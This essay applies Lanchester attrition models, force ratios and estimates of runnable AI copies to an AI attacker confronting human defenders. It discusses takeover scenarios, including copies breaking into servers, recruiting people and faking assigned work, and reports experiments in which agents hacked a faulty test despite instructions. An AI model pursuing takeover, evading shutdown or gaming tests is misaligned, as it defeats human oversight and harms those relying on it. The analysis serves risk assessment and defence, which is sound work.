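This is probably the most useful result for anyone counting AI copies, because the experimenters set the numbers themselves. It suggests that the square law depends on whether several units can attack the same target at once, and that having nearly identical units isn't enough. Ants that grapple at close quarters may not get much chance to attack together.

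Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay think people often did get that chance. Their *Fight the Power* (2015) proposes that the deadliest fighting in human evolution followed the square law, since raiders could gang up on a few victims, and that human judgement about when to fight has adapted to it. They draw on work with wild chimpanzees, in which a model based on the square law predicted when the animals would approach the recorded call of a stranger. According to that model, chimpanzees should join a group fight only when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. This is stronger evidence about how animals judge the odds than about how many would die, which the fire-ant experiment measured.

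### Skill against numbers

The political scientist Stephen Biddle offers a different explanation for why numbers predict so little. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that troops in the open die however many there are. Armies succeed by using terrain and cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy with fire, and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders also need depth and reserves. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for example, the British sent three armoured divisions against a much weaker German force after a huge bombardment. The tanks advanced over open ground with too little infantry, and the British lost several hundred tanks to gain a few miles.

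Modellers can reply that skill of this kind belongs in α and β. Engel recommended choosing the equation that suits the type of battle, then adjusting the coefficients for circumstances such as a strong defensive position. In the Iwo Jima model, the caves and bunkers are represented by making the defenders five times as effective as the attackers. Biddle's account of Goodwood is likewise consistent with a model in which the Germans had a very high β.

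The reply is mathematically sound, but if an analyst works out β from the result, any result will fit the law, so the law predicts nothing. Skill can also change which law applies. Troops who hide and disperse take longer to find, which pushes a fight towards the linear law and makes the enemy's numbers matter less. Crowding more troops into the open mostly gives the enemy more to hit. Biddle's argument therefore applies to the exponents as well as the coefficients, and an estimate that puts all of an attacker's skill into α may still overstate how much its numbers matter.

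### Conquests by small forces

Some writers on AI risk draw a stronger conclusion from history, that a small force can defeat an empire. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses three such conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue against a model of military takeover he considers too simple. He warns that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

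Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. Without the allies, each Spaniard would have had to be at least 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec to break even under the square law. A year earlier, with far fewer allies, the Spaniards had to fight their way out of the same city at night and took heavy losses. Their weapons and tactics were much the same both times, which suggests that the alliance accounted for a large part of the difference.

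Smallpox also helped the Spanish. It killed people on every side, but it destroyed the Aztec chain of command and weakened many of the surviving soldiers. An analyst who fitted an attrition model without first removing those losses would attribute them to Spanish effectiveness.

Disease had already reached the Incas when Francisco Pizarro arrived in their territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured their emperor, Atahualpa, in an ambush and used him to control the country. This case violates two of the attrition conditions because the decisive loss came in a single event and the Incas still had most of their army.

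Disease can't explain the third case, in which Afonso de Albuquerque seized trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. The people there had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. Albuquerque's targets, though, were much smaller. A fleet that can choose which port to attack needs to be stronger only at that port, and holding ports is much less than ruling the countries behind them.

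The three conquests are evidence that an attacker doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined, but they are poor evidence that a few very capable fighters can outfight a vast army. Kokotajlo picked them because they succeeded, so they can't show how often small expeditions failed. The case of Cortés suggests that an estimate of an AI attacker's strength should include the people and organisations it could recruit as well as its copies. Counting only Spaniards would have underestimated the strength of Cortés's side by a factor of about a hundred.

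## Using the three-to-one rule

Values of α and β fitted to one battle rarely suit the next, so planners often use the three-to-one rule instead. The rule makes sense only if a defending unit is much more effective than an attacking one. That may well be true of infantry behind a minefield. An analyst who applies the rule to AI copies has to show that the defenders would have a similar advantage.

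### Versions of the rule

In the version of the three-to-one rule that concerns winning, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared defence. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer defended this version in the 1980s and applied it at each main point of attack. He measured strength in armoured division equivalents, a score that weights a force's weapons and expresses the total as a number of average American armoured divisions.

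In RAND's combat models, both sides lose the same fraction of their force each day at a three-to-one ratio, provided the defender has prepared positions and suitable terrain. Strength is again a score, and the ratio applies to one sector of the front. Davis notes that the same ratio could hold at every level from battalion to corps and still be wrong for a whole theatre.

Army manuals use three to one as a planning figure. The Dupuy Institute traces the current American version to a July 1991 student text from the Army's Command and General Staff College. The text advised planners to begin by placing each unit against an enemy unit one size larger, such as a battalion against a regiment. The ratio applies to each route the enemy might take. A 2019 draft manual has a table of such figures, including 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one, 1 to 1 for a counterattack and 18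 to 1 for the leading element of a penetration. The Institute does not object to this as a first step, since a commander can later reinforce the outnumbered unit, support it with artillery or pull it back.

It objects to the historical claims that the manuals make about the figure. The 1991 text gave a defender facing three times its strength about an even chance of winning, and the Army's 2014 staff manual put the chance at over 50%. Both presented this as historical experience. Neither made clear whether "strength" meant people, firepower or combat power, the Army's term for everything a unit can bring to bear, including leadership and information.

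It matters a great deal whether the ratio counts people or combat power. According to the Dupuy Institute, the historian and retired colonel Trevor Dupuy, for whom it is named, held that whenever an outnumbered force won, it had the greater combat power. If analysts work out combat power from who won, no battle can contradict him. A ratio of people is cruder, but battles can contradict a rule based on it.

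Rules about casualties at three to one also conflict. According to the Dupuy Institute, under a 1958 Army manual an attacker with three times the defender's combat power would lose a third as many troops as the defender. A 1967 edition had equal losses at that ratio for armour. In RAND's version, the attacker loses three times as many troops as the defender. The predicted ratio of attacker to defender losses therefore varies by a factor of nine at the same force ratio.

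### How it entered doctrine

The rule's origins are obscure. Christian reports that Dupuy traced it to an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln argued that the ratio of forces defending Richmond would also be enough to defend Washington. By the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, German doctrine called for three to one against a defender of equal training, equipment and morale. British planners used the ratio in an April 1914 paper on an attack from overseas.

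Some planners used other ratios. In 1941, Major Albert Wedemeyer, who was planning America's mobilisation, assumed that an offensive needed a two-to-one advantage. He applied this to the whole war in Europe and found that the Allies would need 700 to 900 divisions. They couldn't raise that many, so he planned to make up the difference with aircraft and machines.

Force ratios first appeared in US Army doctrine in 1955, in a manual for the umpires of training exercises. An umpire let a unit advance only if it had a decisive superiority of fire, which was seldom less than 2 to 1 and generally 3 or 4 to 1. Against defenders behind cover with a clear field of fire, the unit needed at least 5 to 1. The umpires added up firepower scores and left out reserves and any unit that couldn't reach the fight. General Omar Bradley later complained that umpires' strict use of ratios had taught commanders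 to give up the initiative, or even surrender, unnecessarily.

In Vietnam, American headquarters wanted ten soldiers for every insurgent. When General William Westmoreland concluded that he couldn't get them, he switched to three to one, citing artillery and air power. Christian found no sign that anyone had calculated what the artillery and aircraft were worth. Westmoreland seems to have lowered the threshold to suit the troops available, which is a risk with any rule of thumb not based on measurement.

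The rule became prominent in the Army's 1976 operations manual, written under General William DePuy (who was not connected to Dupuy's institute). The manual advised commanders never to let the enemy outnumber them by more than three to one at the decisive point, and it set the ratio an attacker needed at six to one or more. DePuy explained in 1979 that Army analysts had derived a figure of 2.6 from historical battles and the Army had rounded it up to 3. The battles came from a database compiled by Dupuy's research organisation, HERO. The 1982 edition put less weight on ratios, but the 1991 student text brought the figure back.

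### The dispute of 1988 and 1989

The only sustained public argument about the rule concerned whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe. Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that it could. He estimated that the Warsaw Pact couldn't achieve an overall advantage of much more than two to one. Even if it massed ten divisions on each of six likely routes, its advantage in armoured divisions there would be only about 2.5 to 1. The political scientist Samuel Huntington replied that an attacker using surprise and deception could get well above three to one at a point it chose.

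Joshua Epstein criticized the rule itself in the journal *International Security* in spring 1988. He complained that nobody had specified which units to count, and he listed nine breakthrough battles that the attacker had won with a force ratio of less than three to one. He also used Dupuy's data to argue that attackers had succeeded in about half of the engagements in which they were outnumbered.

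A year later, Mearsheimer replied that the rule covers only attempts to break through a defended front, so Epstein's general statistics were irrelevant. He argued that a defender who chooses the ground, digs in and lays obstacles can inflict more casualties than an exposed attacker can, and that an attacker without superior numbers will have to call off the assault. He also maintained that Epstein's nine cases contained errors and took no account of surprise or differences in troop quality.

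In the same issue, Epstein asked what counted as a breakthrough battle and whether the ratio included reserves. Mearsheimer wanted to adjust the scores of armies with unequal fighting skills but had given no method. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989), a review of this literature in *World Politics*, partly supports each of them. It accepts that Epstein's nine battles don't clearly refute the rule, but it also raises the problem of how anyone could test the rule rigorously. I think Epstein has the stronger argument, because an analyst who can adjust the scores after the battle can make the results fit almost any ratio.

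Epstein wanted to replace the threshold with his own adaptive dynamic model. In it, the defender withdraws when its daily casualty rate exceeds the level it will tolerate, and withdraws faster the further the rate rises above that level. Giving up ground makes the fighting less intense, which reduces losses. The attacker slows down when its own casualties exceed what it will tolerate. The model calculates both casualties and the movement of the front, using each day's results to calculate the next day's. This is closer to how armies behave than a fixed ratio is, but someone still has to supply the tolerances and the rate at which the two sides exchange losses. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* concludes that models of both kinds are too uncertain to settle how many troops a country needs.

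Figures cited in that review show how much NATO's requirement depended on the chosen ratio. After 100 days of mobilisation, the Warsaw Pact would have had about 81 armoured division equivalents in central Europe and NATO about 46. NATO needed only 27 to keep the overall ratio at 3 to 1, but 54 to keep it at 1.5 to 1. It therefore had either 19 too many or 8 too few, while the US political debate was about adding or removing one or two.

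The editors closed the discussion after publishing a letter from Dupuy in summer 1989. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes the letter as a defence of his research against Mearsheimer's criticisms. According to an answer by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, reproduced in the Dupuy Institute's *AI and the 3-to-1 rule (AI issue #4)*, Dupuy called the rule a "crude rule of thumb" in the letter, based only on the fact that attackers with such an advantage had usually won. According to the same answer, attackers in HERO's data won 74% of the time when they had at least three times the defender's manpower, but only 17.7% of the 598 battles reached that ratio.

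### Win rates by force ratio

HERO's data had serious faults. *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (Helmbold and Khan, 1986) analysed all 601 battles for the Army and reported that the data contained typing errors and ambiguous categories, and lacked figures for strength partway through a battle. The Dupuy Institute has since published win rates from two other databases, one covering engagements between divisions from 1904 to 1991 and the other battles from 1600 to 1900. Both use headcounts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the number of cases in brackets, and combines the smallest bands at each end.

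| Attackers per defender | Divisions, 1904–1991, full set of 672 | Same, without limited attacks, 570 | Battles, 1600–1900, 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 18% (11) | 20% (10) | 54% (13) |
| 0.5–0.99 | 42% (77) | 52% (62) | 54% (81) |
| 1.0–1.49 | 55% (150) | 62% (133) | 56% (71) |
| 1.5–1.99 | 59% (123) | 66% (108) | 63% (38) |
| 2.0–2.49 | 71% (56) | 80% (49) | 50% (16) |
| 2.5–2.99 | 83% (53) | 83% (48) | 57% (7) |
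| 3.0–3.49 | 69% (48) | 70% (40) | 100% (5) |
| 3.5–3.99 | 77% (30) | 76% (29) | 0% (2) |
| 4.0–5.99 | 65% (66) | 73% (55) | 75% (4) |
| 6 and above | 95% (39) | 94% (36) | 67% (6) |

The bands in the Dupuy Institute's full set add up to 653 engagements, not 672, but the smaller set is complete and follows much the same pattern. In the modern data, attackers won more than half the time at ratios just above one to one, and 83% of the time at 2.5 to 2.99. The win rate does not jump at three to one. It is lower just above that ratio than just below it, although with about 50 cases in each band, chance could explain much of the drop.

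The earlier battles show hardly any pattern. They include 49 from the American Civil War, in which the two armies had similar weapons and training. Attackers won 5 of the 14 Civil War battles fought at force ratios of 1.0 to 1.47, and 3 of the 6 at 2.1 to 2.31. Only three Civil War attacks had odds of three to one or better. All three succeeded, but that is too few to establish a threshold.

Differences between armies often mattered more than numbers. In fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attackers with 1.18 to 1.87 times the defenders' numbers succeeded in 94% of 17 engagements, while Soviet attackers with 1.2 to 1.65 times the numbers succeeded in half of 11. In the Arab-Israeli wars, attackers won 76% of the 17 engagements in which they were outnumbered, and 16 of those attacks were Israeli. Only one of the six attacks at between three and four to one succeeded, so the force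 ratios alone would misleadingly suggest that extra troops were a handicap.

### Why the win rates mislead

Commanders tend to attack where they expect to win, often because they have some advantage that a headcount misses, such as surprise or better training. Suppose they get 100 chances to attack at 1.2 to 1. In 30 of these the defence is weak and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. In the other 70 the defence is strong and an attack would succeed 10% of the time. If the commanders take all 30 chances against weak defences and ten of those against strong ones, they can expect to win 25 of 40 attacks, or 63%. If they took all 100 chances, they could expect to win 31%.

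Selection also works in the other direction, because a commander who faces a strong position may wait for more troops. Attacks at high ratios therefore probably include more of the hard cases, which would lower the win rate at three to one and make numerical superiority look less useful than it is. The tables refute the claim that defenders have historically won half the time at three to one, but they can't be used to predict what a given ratio will achieve for a particular attacker.

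Historical win rates are a better guide for an AI attacker that can search thousands of targets for a weak one, because the commanders in the records also chose their battles. If an estimate concerns one named target, such as a well-guarded data centre, these rates probably overstate the attacker's chances.

### The advantage hidden in the ratio

If the two sides break even at three to one, as the rule assumes, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker under Lanchester's square law and three times as effective under his linear law.

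Under the square law, the effectiveness advantage each defender needs to break even is the square of the force ratio, so the 1976 manual's six to one would require each defender to be 36 times as effective as each attacker. The planning table's 18 to 1 would require a factor of 324, which is a good reason not to read it as a break-even ratio.

Davis gives a formula for force ratios away from the break-even point. With a ninefold advantage for the defender, the attacker's fractional loss rate divided by the defender's is 9/F², where F is the force ratio. The attacker's fractional loss rate is therefore 2.25 times the defender's at 2 to 1 and a quarter of the defender's at 6 to 1.

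The Dupuy Institute tested the equal-loss version on 98 modern engagements at ratios of 2.5 to 3.5. The two sides' fractional losses were within a factor of two in only 19 of them. In 71, the attacker's fractional loss was less than half the defender's. Under the square law, at exactly three to one, that would mean a defender was less than 4.5 times as effective as an attacker. Prisoners may explain some of the gap if the figures count them, as the Institute's study of earlier battles does, because a beaten defender can lose thousands of men who surrender after the fighting is decided.

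Other estimates also fall below nine. In the square-law fit for Iwo Jima, the Japanese, fighting from caves and bunkers, were about five times as effective as the Americans. Dupuy estimated that defending multiplies a force's combat power by about 1.3 to more than 3, depending on the terrain and the time available to prepare. If combat power is proportional to numbers, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a break-even ratio of 1.5 to 1. Three to one is therefore near the top of his range and suits a strong, well-prepared position better than an average one.

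*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (December 2025) adds chance to the square law. It models each army's strength as changing the way Lanchester's equations predict, but with random fluctuations. The method assigns a probability to every path the battle could take, then uses the most likely path to approximate the attacker's chance of winning. In the worked example, 60 attackers face 20 defenders.

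The critical advantage for the defender is 9.0 when both sides can tolerate the same proportion of losses. It falls to 6.12 when the attacker gives up after losing 30% and the defender after losing 50%. When the tolerances are equal, the attacker starts with the better chance of winning if the defender's advantage is below the critical value, and the defender does if it is above, but the odds move closer to even as the battle goes on. When the defender can tolerate more losses than the attacker, it can still have the better chance below the critical value.

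This doesn't independently support the rule, because the 9.0 comes from assuming a draw at three to one under the ordinary square law and working backwards. The model also assumes constant effectiveness and no reinforcements, and it treats soldiers as identical units whose chances of survival are independent. Its random term appears too large, because the derivation applies the whole force's loss rate to each soldier before adding up the variation, which overstates the variance by a factor equal to the size of the force. This error would affect the probabilities but not the critical values. For AI copies, the independence assumption is the most doubtful, since a shared flaw or a power cut could remove thousands at once.

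### Before applying it to AI copies

The rule depends on the defender having a physical advantage. A trench helps because the people in it are hard to hit while attackers cross open ground towards them. Ground robots must cross the same ground, so the rule may be a reasonable starting point for a robot assault on prepared positions. The trench gives the defenders no advantage against an attacker that breaks into their supply computers, because that attacker never crosses the ground.

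Without a defensive advantage, the threshold can be far lower than three to one. Davis calculates that in mobile combat the break-even ratio for a whole theatre may be about 0.8 or 0.9, because the attacker gains from choosing where to concentrate. An analyst who uses three to one there would overestimate the force an attacker needs by a factor of more than three. The rule can also underestimate the force needed. If a defender keeps essential records on a disconnected machine in a locked room, even three thousand copies per defender won't get at them. No value of β describes this protection, because it works as a barrier.

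Tolerance for losses also changes the threshold. Suppose defenders have the full ninefold advantage but withdraw after losing half their number, while the attacker is willing to lose every machine. Under the square law, the attacker breaks even at about 2.6 to 1, or at 1.8 to 1 if the defenders withdraw after losing 20%.

There is also almost no historical evidence at the ratios people imagine for AI. Only two of the 570 engagements in the smaller modern set had more than 18 attackers per defender. At much higher ratios, force-to-space limits (how many units can fight along a given stretch of front) may matter more than the total number of attackers. The same problem affects Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's use of the rule to study what happens when both sides grow. Even if AI copies outnumbered defenders by a thousand to one, exceeding the three-to-one threshold wouldn't be enough to predict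 that they would win.

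## Counting AI copies as a fighting force

An analyst applying an attrition model or a force ratio to an AI attacker needs a figure for A, the number of attacking units. Published estimates of how many copies could run, or how many workers they would equal, range from about 100,000 to several billion. They differ mainly in whose computers they include and how much computing power they assume per copy. Even an accurate count can overstate an attacker's strength, because copies of one model may repeat each other's work or all make the same mistake.

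### From chips to copies

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by what one copy uses. Analysts usually measure both in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. A company with 10^20 FLOP/s to spare could run a million copies that each use 10^14.

Analysts compare copies with people by adjusting for speed and hours. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, while an employee works 40, so at human speed the copy does the work of 4.2 employees. At ten times human speed, it does the work of 42.

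The adjusted figure is useful in economics but shouldn't replace A in Lanchester's equations, because speed and hours belong in α. If each of a million copies does the work of 4.2 people, α is multiplied by 4.2, and so is the force's strength under the square law. Entering 4.2 million units instead multiplies the strength by 17.6, even though the defender still has only a million copies to shut down.

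The computing power a copy uses depends on its task. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much text Nvidia's 3.4 million newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run one large open model. The chips produce 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second when each request includes 8,000 tokens of earlier text, but only 500 million when it includes 128,000. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed the calculation allows, the chips could run about 570 million copies with the shorter earlier text but only 14 million with the longer. A copy in the middle of a long operation has a lot of earlier text to keep track of, so an estimate for an attacker should probably start near the lower figure.

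Reasoning at length before each step also uses computing power. The first model capable enough to be dangerous might need so much reasoning that its owner could run far fewer copies than the price of running today's models suggests.

### Karnofsky's argument and a reply

Holden Karnofsky relied on a headcount in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they attacked, leaving aside whether they ever would. He assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036 and be only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, whereas other writers had imagined one far more intelligent than any person.

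Karnofsky's calculation depends on the assumption that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would use 10^14 a second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could use the computing power that trained the model to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He added that the copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run on less computing power, which might take their number into the billions.

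The 300 million figure is an amount of running time, so the size of the force depends on how long the training took. The developer's machines could run about 300 million copies at once if it took a year, or more than a billion if it took three months. The size also depends on how much computation each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is about a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Using her estimate and changing nothing else leaves enough computation to run about 30 million copies for a year. Karnofsky points out that using all of her central assumptions would produce more copies than his own figure, because they also increase the computation needed for training.

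People could switch off the servers, which Karnofsky thinks would make an attack harder without preventing it. The copies might persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or stay on a company's machines and fake their assigned work.

One reply to Karnofsky is that a takeover is plausible but doesn't depend on hundreds of millions of copies. A company that suddenly gained a million workers would have to decide what each should do and who would check the results. Much of the work of turning an invention into a product depends on factories, trials and regulators, which more desk workers can't speed up much. Rival governments would also be competing for chips long before 2036. They might already have built protected data centres and given AI systems military work, which could help an AI attacker more than another hundred million copies would.

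Part of Karnofsky's essay supports this reply. He describes a world in which people deliberately run very few copies, and one system breaks into some servers, copies itself a few times, recruits a few people and earns money to rent more machines. It starts with so few copies that the outcome depends on whether they gain resources faster than people take them away. His larger figure is a reasonable estimate of how many copies a developer's computers could run under his assumptions, but it doesn't measure how much damage each copy could do, which an attrition model needs to produce an answer.

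### Whose computers each estimate assumes

More recent estimates start from existing chips or from forecasts of chip production. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, counts only the computers that OpenAI was using to run its models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates from this computing power and ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

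Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million people. GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task from the evaluation group METR that takes a person about an hour. On that basis, it equals 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), who made the estimate, summarized it as "tens of millions" and limited it to a narrow set of tasks. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain would give only about 100,000 workers, 800 times fewer than the 80 million from the first method.

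*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) instead estimates how many agents the whole world's AI chips could run. A shortage of fast memory limits chip production, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models at the same time. Working around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye caution that data centre construction could delay the use of these chips, and that their comparison measures hours worked, not the quality of the work.

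No single attacker has all those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the low end of its estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at about 10% at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's projection could run 3 to 17 million of the most capable agents in that projection if it used the chips for nothing else. This is consistent with the 2026 suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a developer could run "millions of instances" of a model on the computers that trained it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the shares of five leading developers.

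AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects far fewer copies, but very fast ones. In the scenario, by the end of 2027 a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Epoch AI's calculation uses a human speed of 380 words a minute, which would make 500 words a second 79 times human speed. Multiplying the number of copies by a speed factor therefore adds another uncertain guess to the estimate.

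| Estimate | Size | Computers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | About 300 million copies for a year | The developer's training computers, around 2036 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | Those OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 |
| Amodei, 2026 | Millions of copies | The developer's training computers |
| AI 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 6% of one company's computers, end of 2027 |
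| Li and Bye | 33 to 171 million copies, or 1.9 billion of a cheaper model | All AI chips worldwide that memory supplies for 2025–2027 allow |

These figures go out of date quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as computing power, so an analyst who tracks only the number and speed of chips will underestimate the growth in copies. Most of this capacity is already in use, however. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. If an attacker took over a large share of the chips, the paying customers using them would notice.

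### Losses and replacement

To allow for copies that the attacker restarts, an analyst can use a version of the square law with resupply, which Bellany proposed in 1999 and the lecture notes *War Duration* explain. He supposed that each side has a ceiling on its force and replaces its losses faster the further it is below that ceiling. For m copies facing n defenders, the equation is

dm/dt = ρ(K − m) − αn

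K is the ceiling, here the number of copies the attacker's machines can hold. The refill rate ρ is how quickly the attacker fills empty places. Bellany's α is the number of copies each defender removes per day, so it corresponds to β in Lanchester's equations above.

Suppose K is 1,000,000, ρ is 1 a day, and 10,000 defenders each remove 10 copies a day. The force stops shrinking when dm/dt is zero, which happens at

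m = K − αn/ρ = 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000

A force that starts at the ceiling falls to about 937,000 copies after one day and 905,000 after three, then barely changes. The defenders remove ten million copies in a hundred days and still face 900,000.

Doubling the number of defenders would cut the force to 800,000, while removing half the attacker's machines would cut it to 400,000 with no extra defenders. Permanently seizing machines with room for 100,000 copies reduces the force as much as all 10,000 defenders do by removing copies every day. In this example, defenders should therefore focus on chips, electricity and rented accounts before individual copies.

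Slowing the restarts can also work. If defenders cancel stolen passwords and block downloads until ρ falls to 0.1, the force shrinks towards zero, with about 37% left after ten days and 5% after thirty. This result is too favourable to the defenders, because under the equation they remove 100,000 copies a day however few are left to find. If they instead find and remove a tenth of the running copies each day, as they might if the copies were hidden, the force settles at about 909,000 when ρ is 1 and at 500,000 when ρ is 0.1.

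If both sides can replace their losses quickly enough, neither runs out of troops and the model settles into a stalemate. Bellany thought this explained why major twentieth-century wars tended to outlast expectations, and why armies came to attack the enemy's supplies as well as its front line. The 1982 Falklands war may have been short because neither side could easily send more forces. *War Duration* remarks that others might not have drawn the same conclusions from the same equations, which is a fair criticism of his account of the history. The case for attacking an AI system's machines is stronger because it follows directly from the formula.

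Bellany treats the ceiling as fixed, but AI copies might raise it by breaking into more computers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that gains members this way and loses them when defenders find them or their computing budget runs out. If every agent works alone, the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. If a larger group has a better chance of breaking in, there may be a critical size below which it dies out and above which it keeps growing. In their example, a group of 16 shrinks, but a group of more than about 463 equally capable agents grows.

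Crawley and Tanaka chose those numbers to illustrate the idea, and their model doesn't show whether any existing group of agents is close to such a threshold. They also assumed that there are always more computers to take and that defenders are no more likely to notice an agent in a large group than in a small one. Either assumption could fail well before the group reached a million. Still, the model gives a good reason not to conclude from a test with 16 agents that 10,000 would be harmless.

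### When copies fail together

Suppose 1,000 copies each make one attempt at a task, with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is 1%. The average number of successes is ten in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at averages will miss the difference.

Most real cases probably fall in between. If the 1,000 copies form 100 groups of ten, and the copies in each group succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 63%. With ten groups of 100, it is just under 10%. The chance depends on the number of groups, so adding copies to an existing group doesn't change it.

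Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a measured success rate alone. If a model tries to pick 100 different locks, once each, and opens one, it may have a 1% chance with any lock, or one lock in 100 may have a fault that it finds every time. In the second case, another thousand attempts on a sound lock will achieve nothing. Researchers can find out which explanation is right by having the model try the same lock many times.

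There may also be a limit on the chance of success, however many copies are used. Suppose a tenth of all locks are faulty, each attempt on a faulty lock has a 10% chance of success, and attempts on other locks always fail. The average success rate is again 1%. After 44 attempts on one randomly chosen lock, the chance of having opened it is 9.9%, and even a million attempts can't raise it above 10%.

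Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems of the same lineage may share weights (the numbers that make up the model), training infrastructure and the computers they run on, so one failure can affect many systems at once. If the attackers are copies of one model, a flaw in its weights would make their attempts fail together.

An attacker can make its copies less alike by giving them different instructions or mixing several models. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, so two copies with identical instructions may try different things. This variety helps only if the model has some chance of finding the right idea, even one in a thousand.

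Even successful copies may duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that doubling everything a factory uses should at least double its output, whereas two research teams might make the same discovery, which is worth almost nothing the second time. Similarly, two copies looking for a weakness in a defence might find the same one. Duplication is less of a problem if the attacker can divide the work in advance, for example by giving each copy its own list of passwords to try.

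### Experiments with teams of agents

There is little direct evidence on how a team's results change as it grows into the thousands. Crawley and Tanaka cite work by Zhan and colleagues in which pass rates on software reproduction tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from one agent to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and reaching about a million takes ten more. If the trend continued, the second thousandfold increase would add only as much as the first. Under the linear law, that second increase would multiply the force's strength by a thousand.

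Adding agents brings similarly modest returns in Crawley and Tanaka's own formula. In their illustration, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success, and each doubling reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so a million agents would have a 39% chance of success. They also point out that OpenAI has published team results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

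Agents that communicate may also become more alike. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated this way. Of those that saw the checking system accept a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

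In larger experiments, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, let each one see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheater. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Copies that begin as independent units could therefore start to succeed or fail together while they work. An analyst who measured their independence before they communicated would get the wrong answer. How far this applies to an attack is uncertain, because every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%, and none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second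 problem cheated on it.

### What copies gain by sharing

The shared record that spread a forbidden method could also spread a useful one. One of Vaid's explanations is that the agents copied a teammate's cheat because it gave them code that worked, when every correct solution had failed the faulty test. An attacker would want a successful trick to reach all its copies just as quickly. Epoch AI makes a similar point about ordinary work in its 2025 estimate of digital workers. If millions of copies could learn on the job and share what they learned, they would build up knowledge much faster than people, who have to teach each other one at a time.

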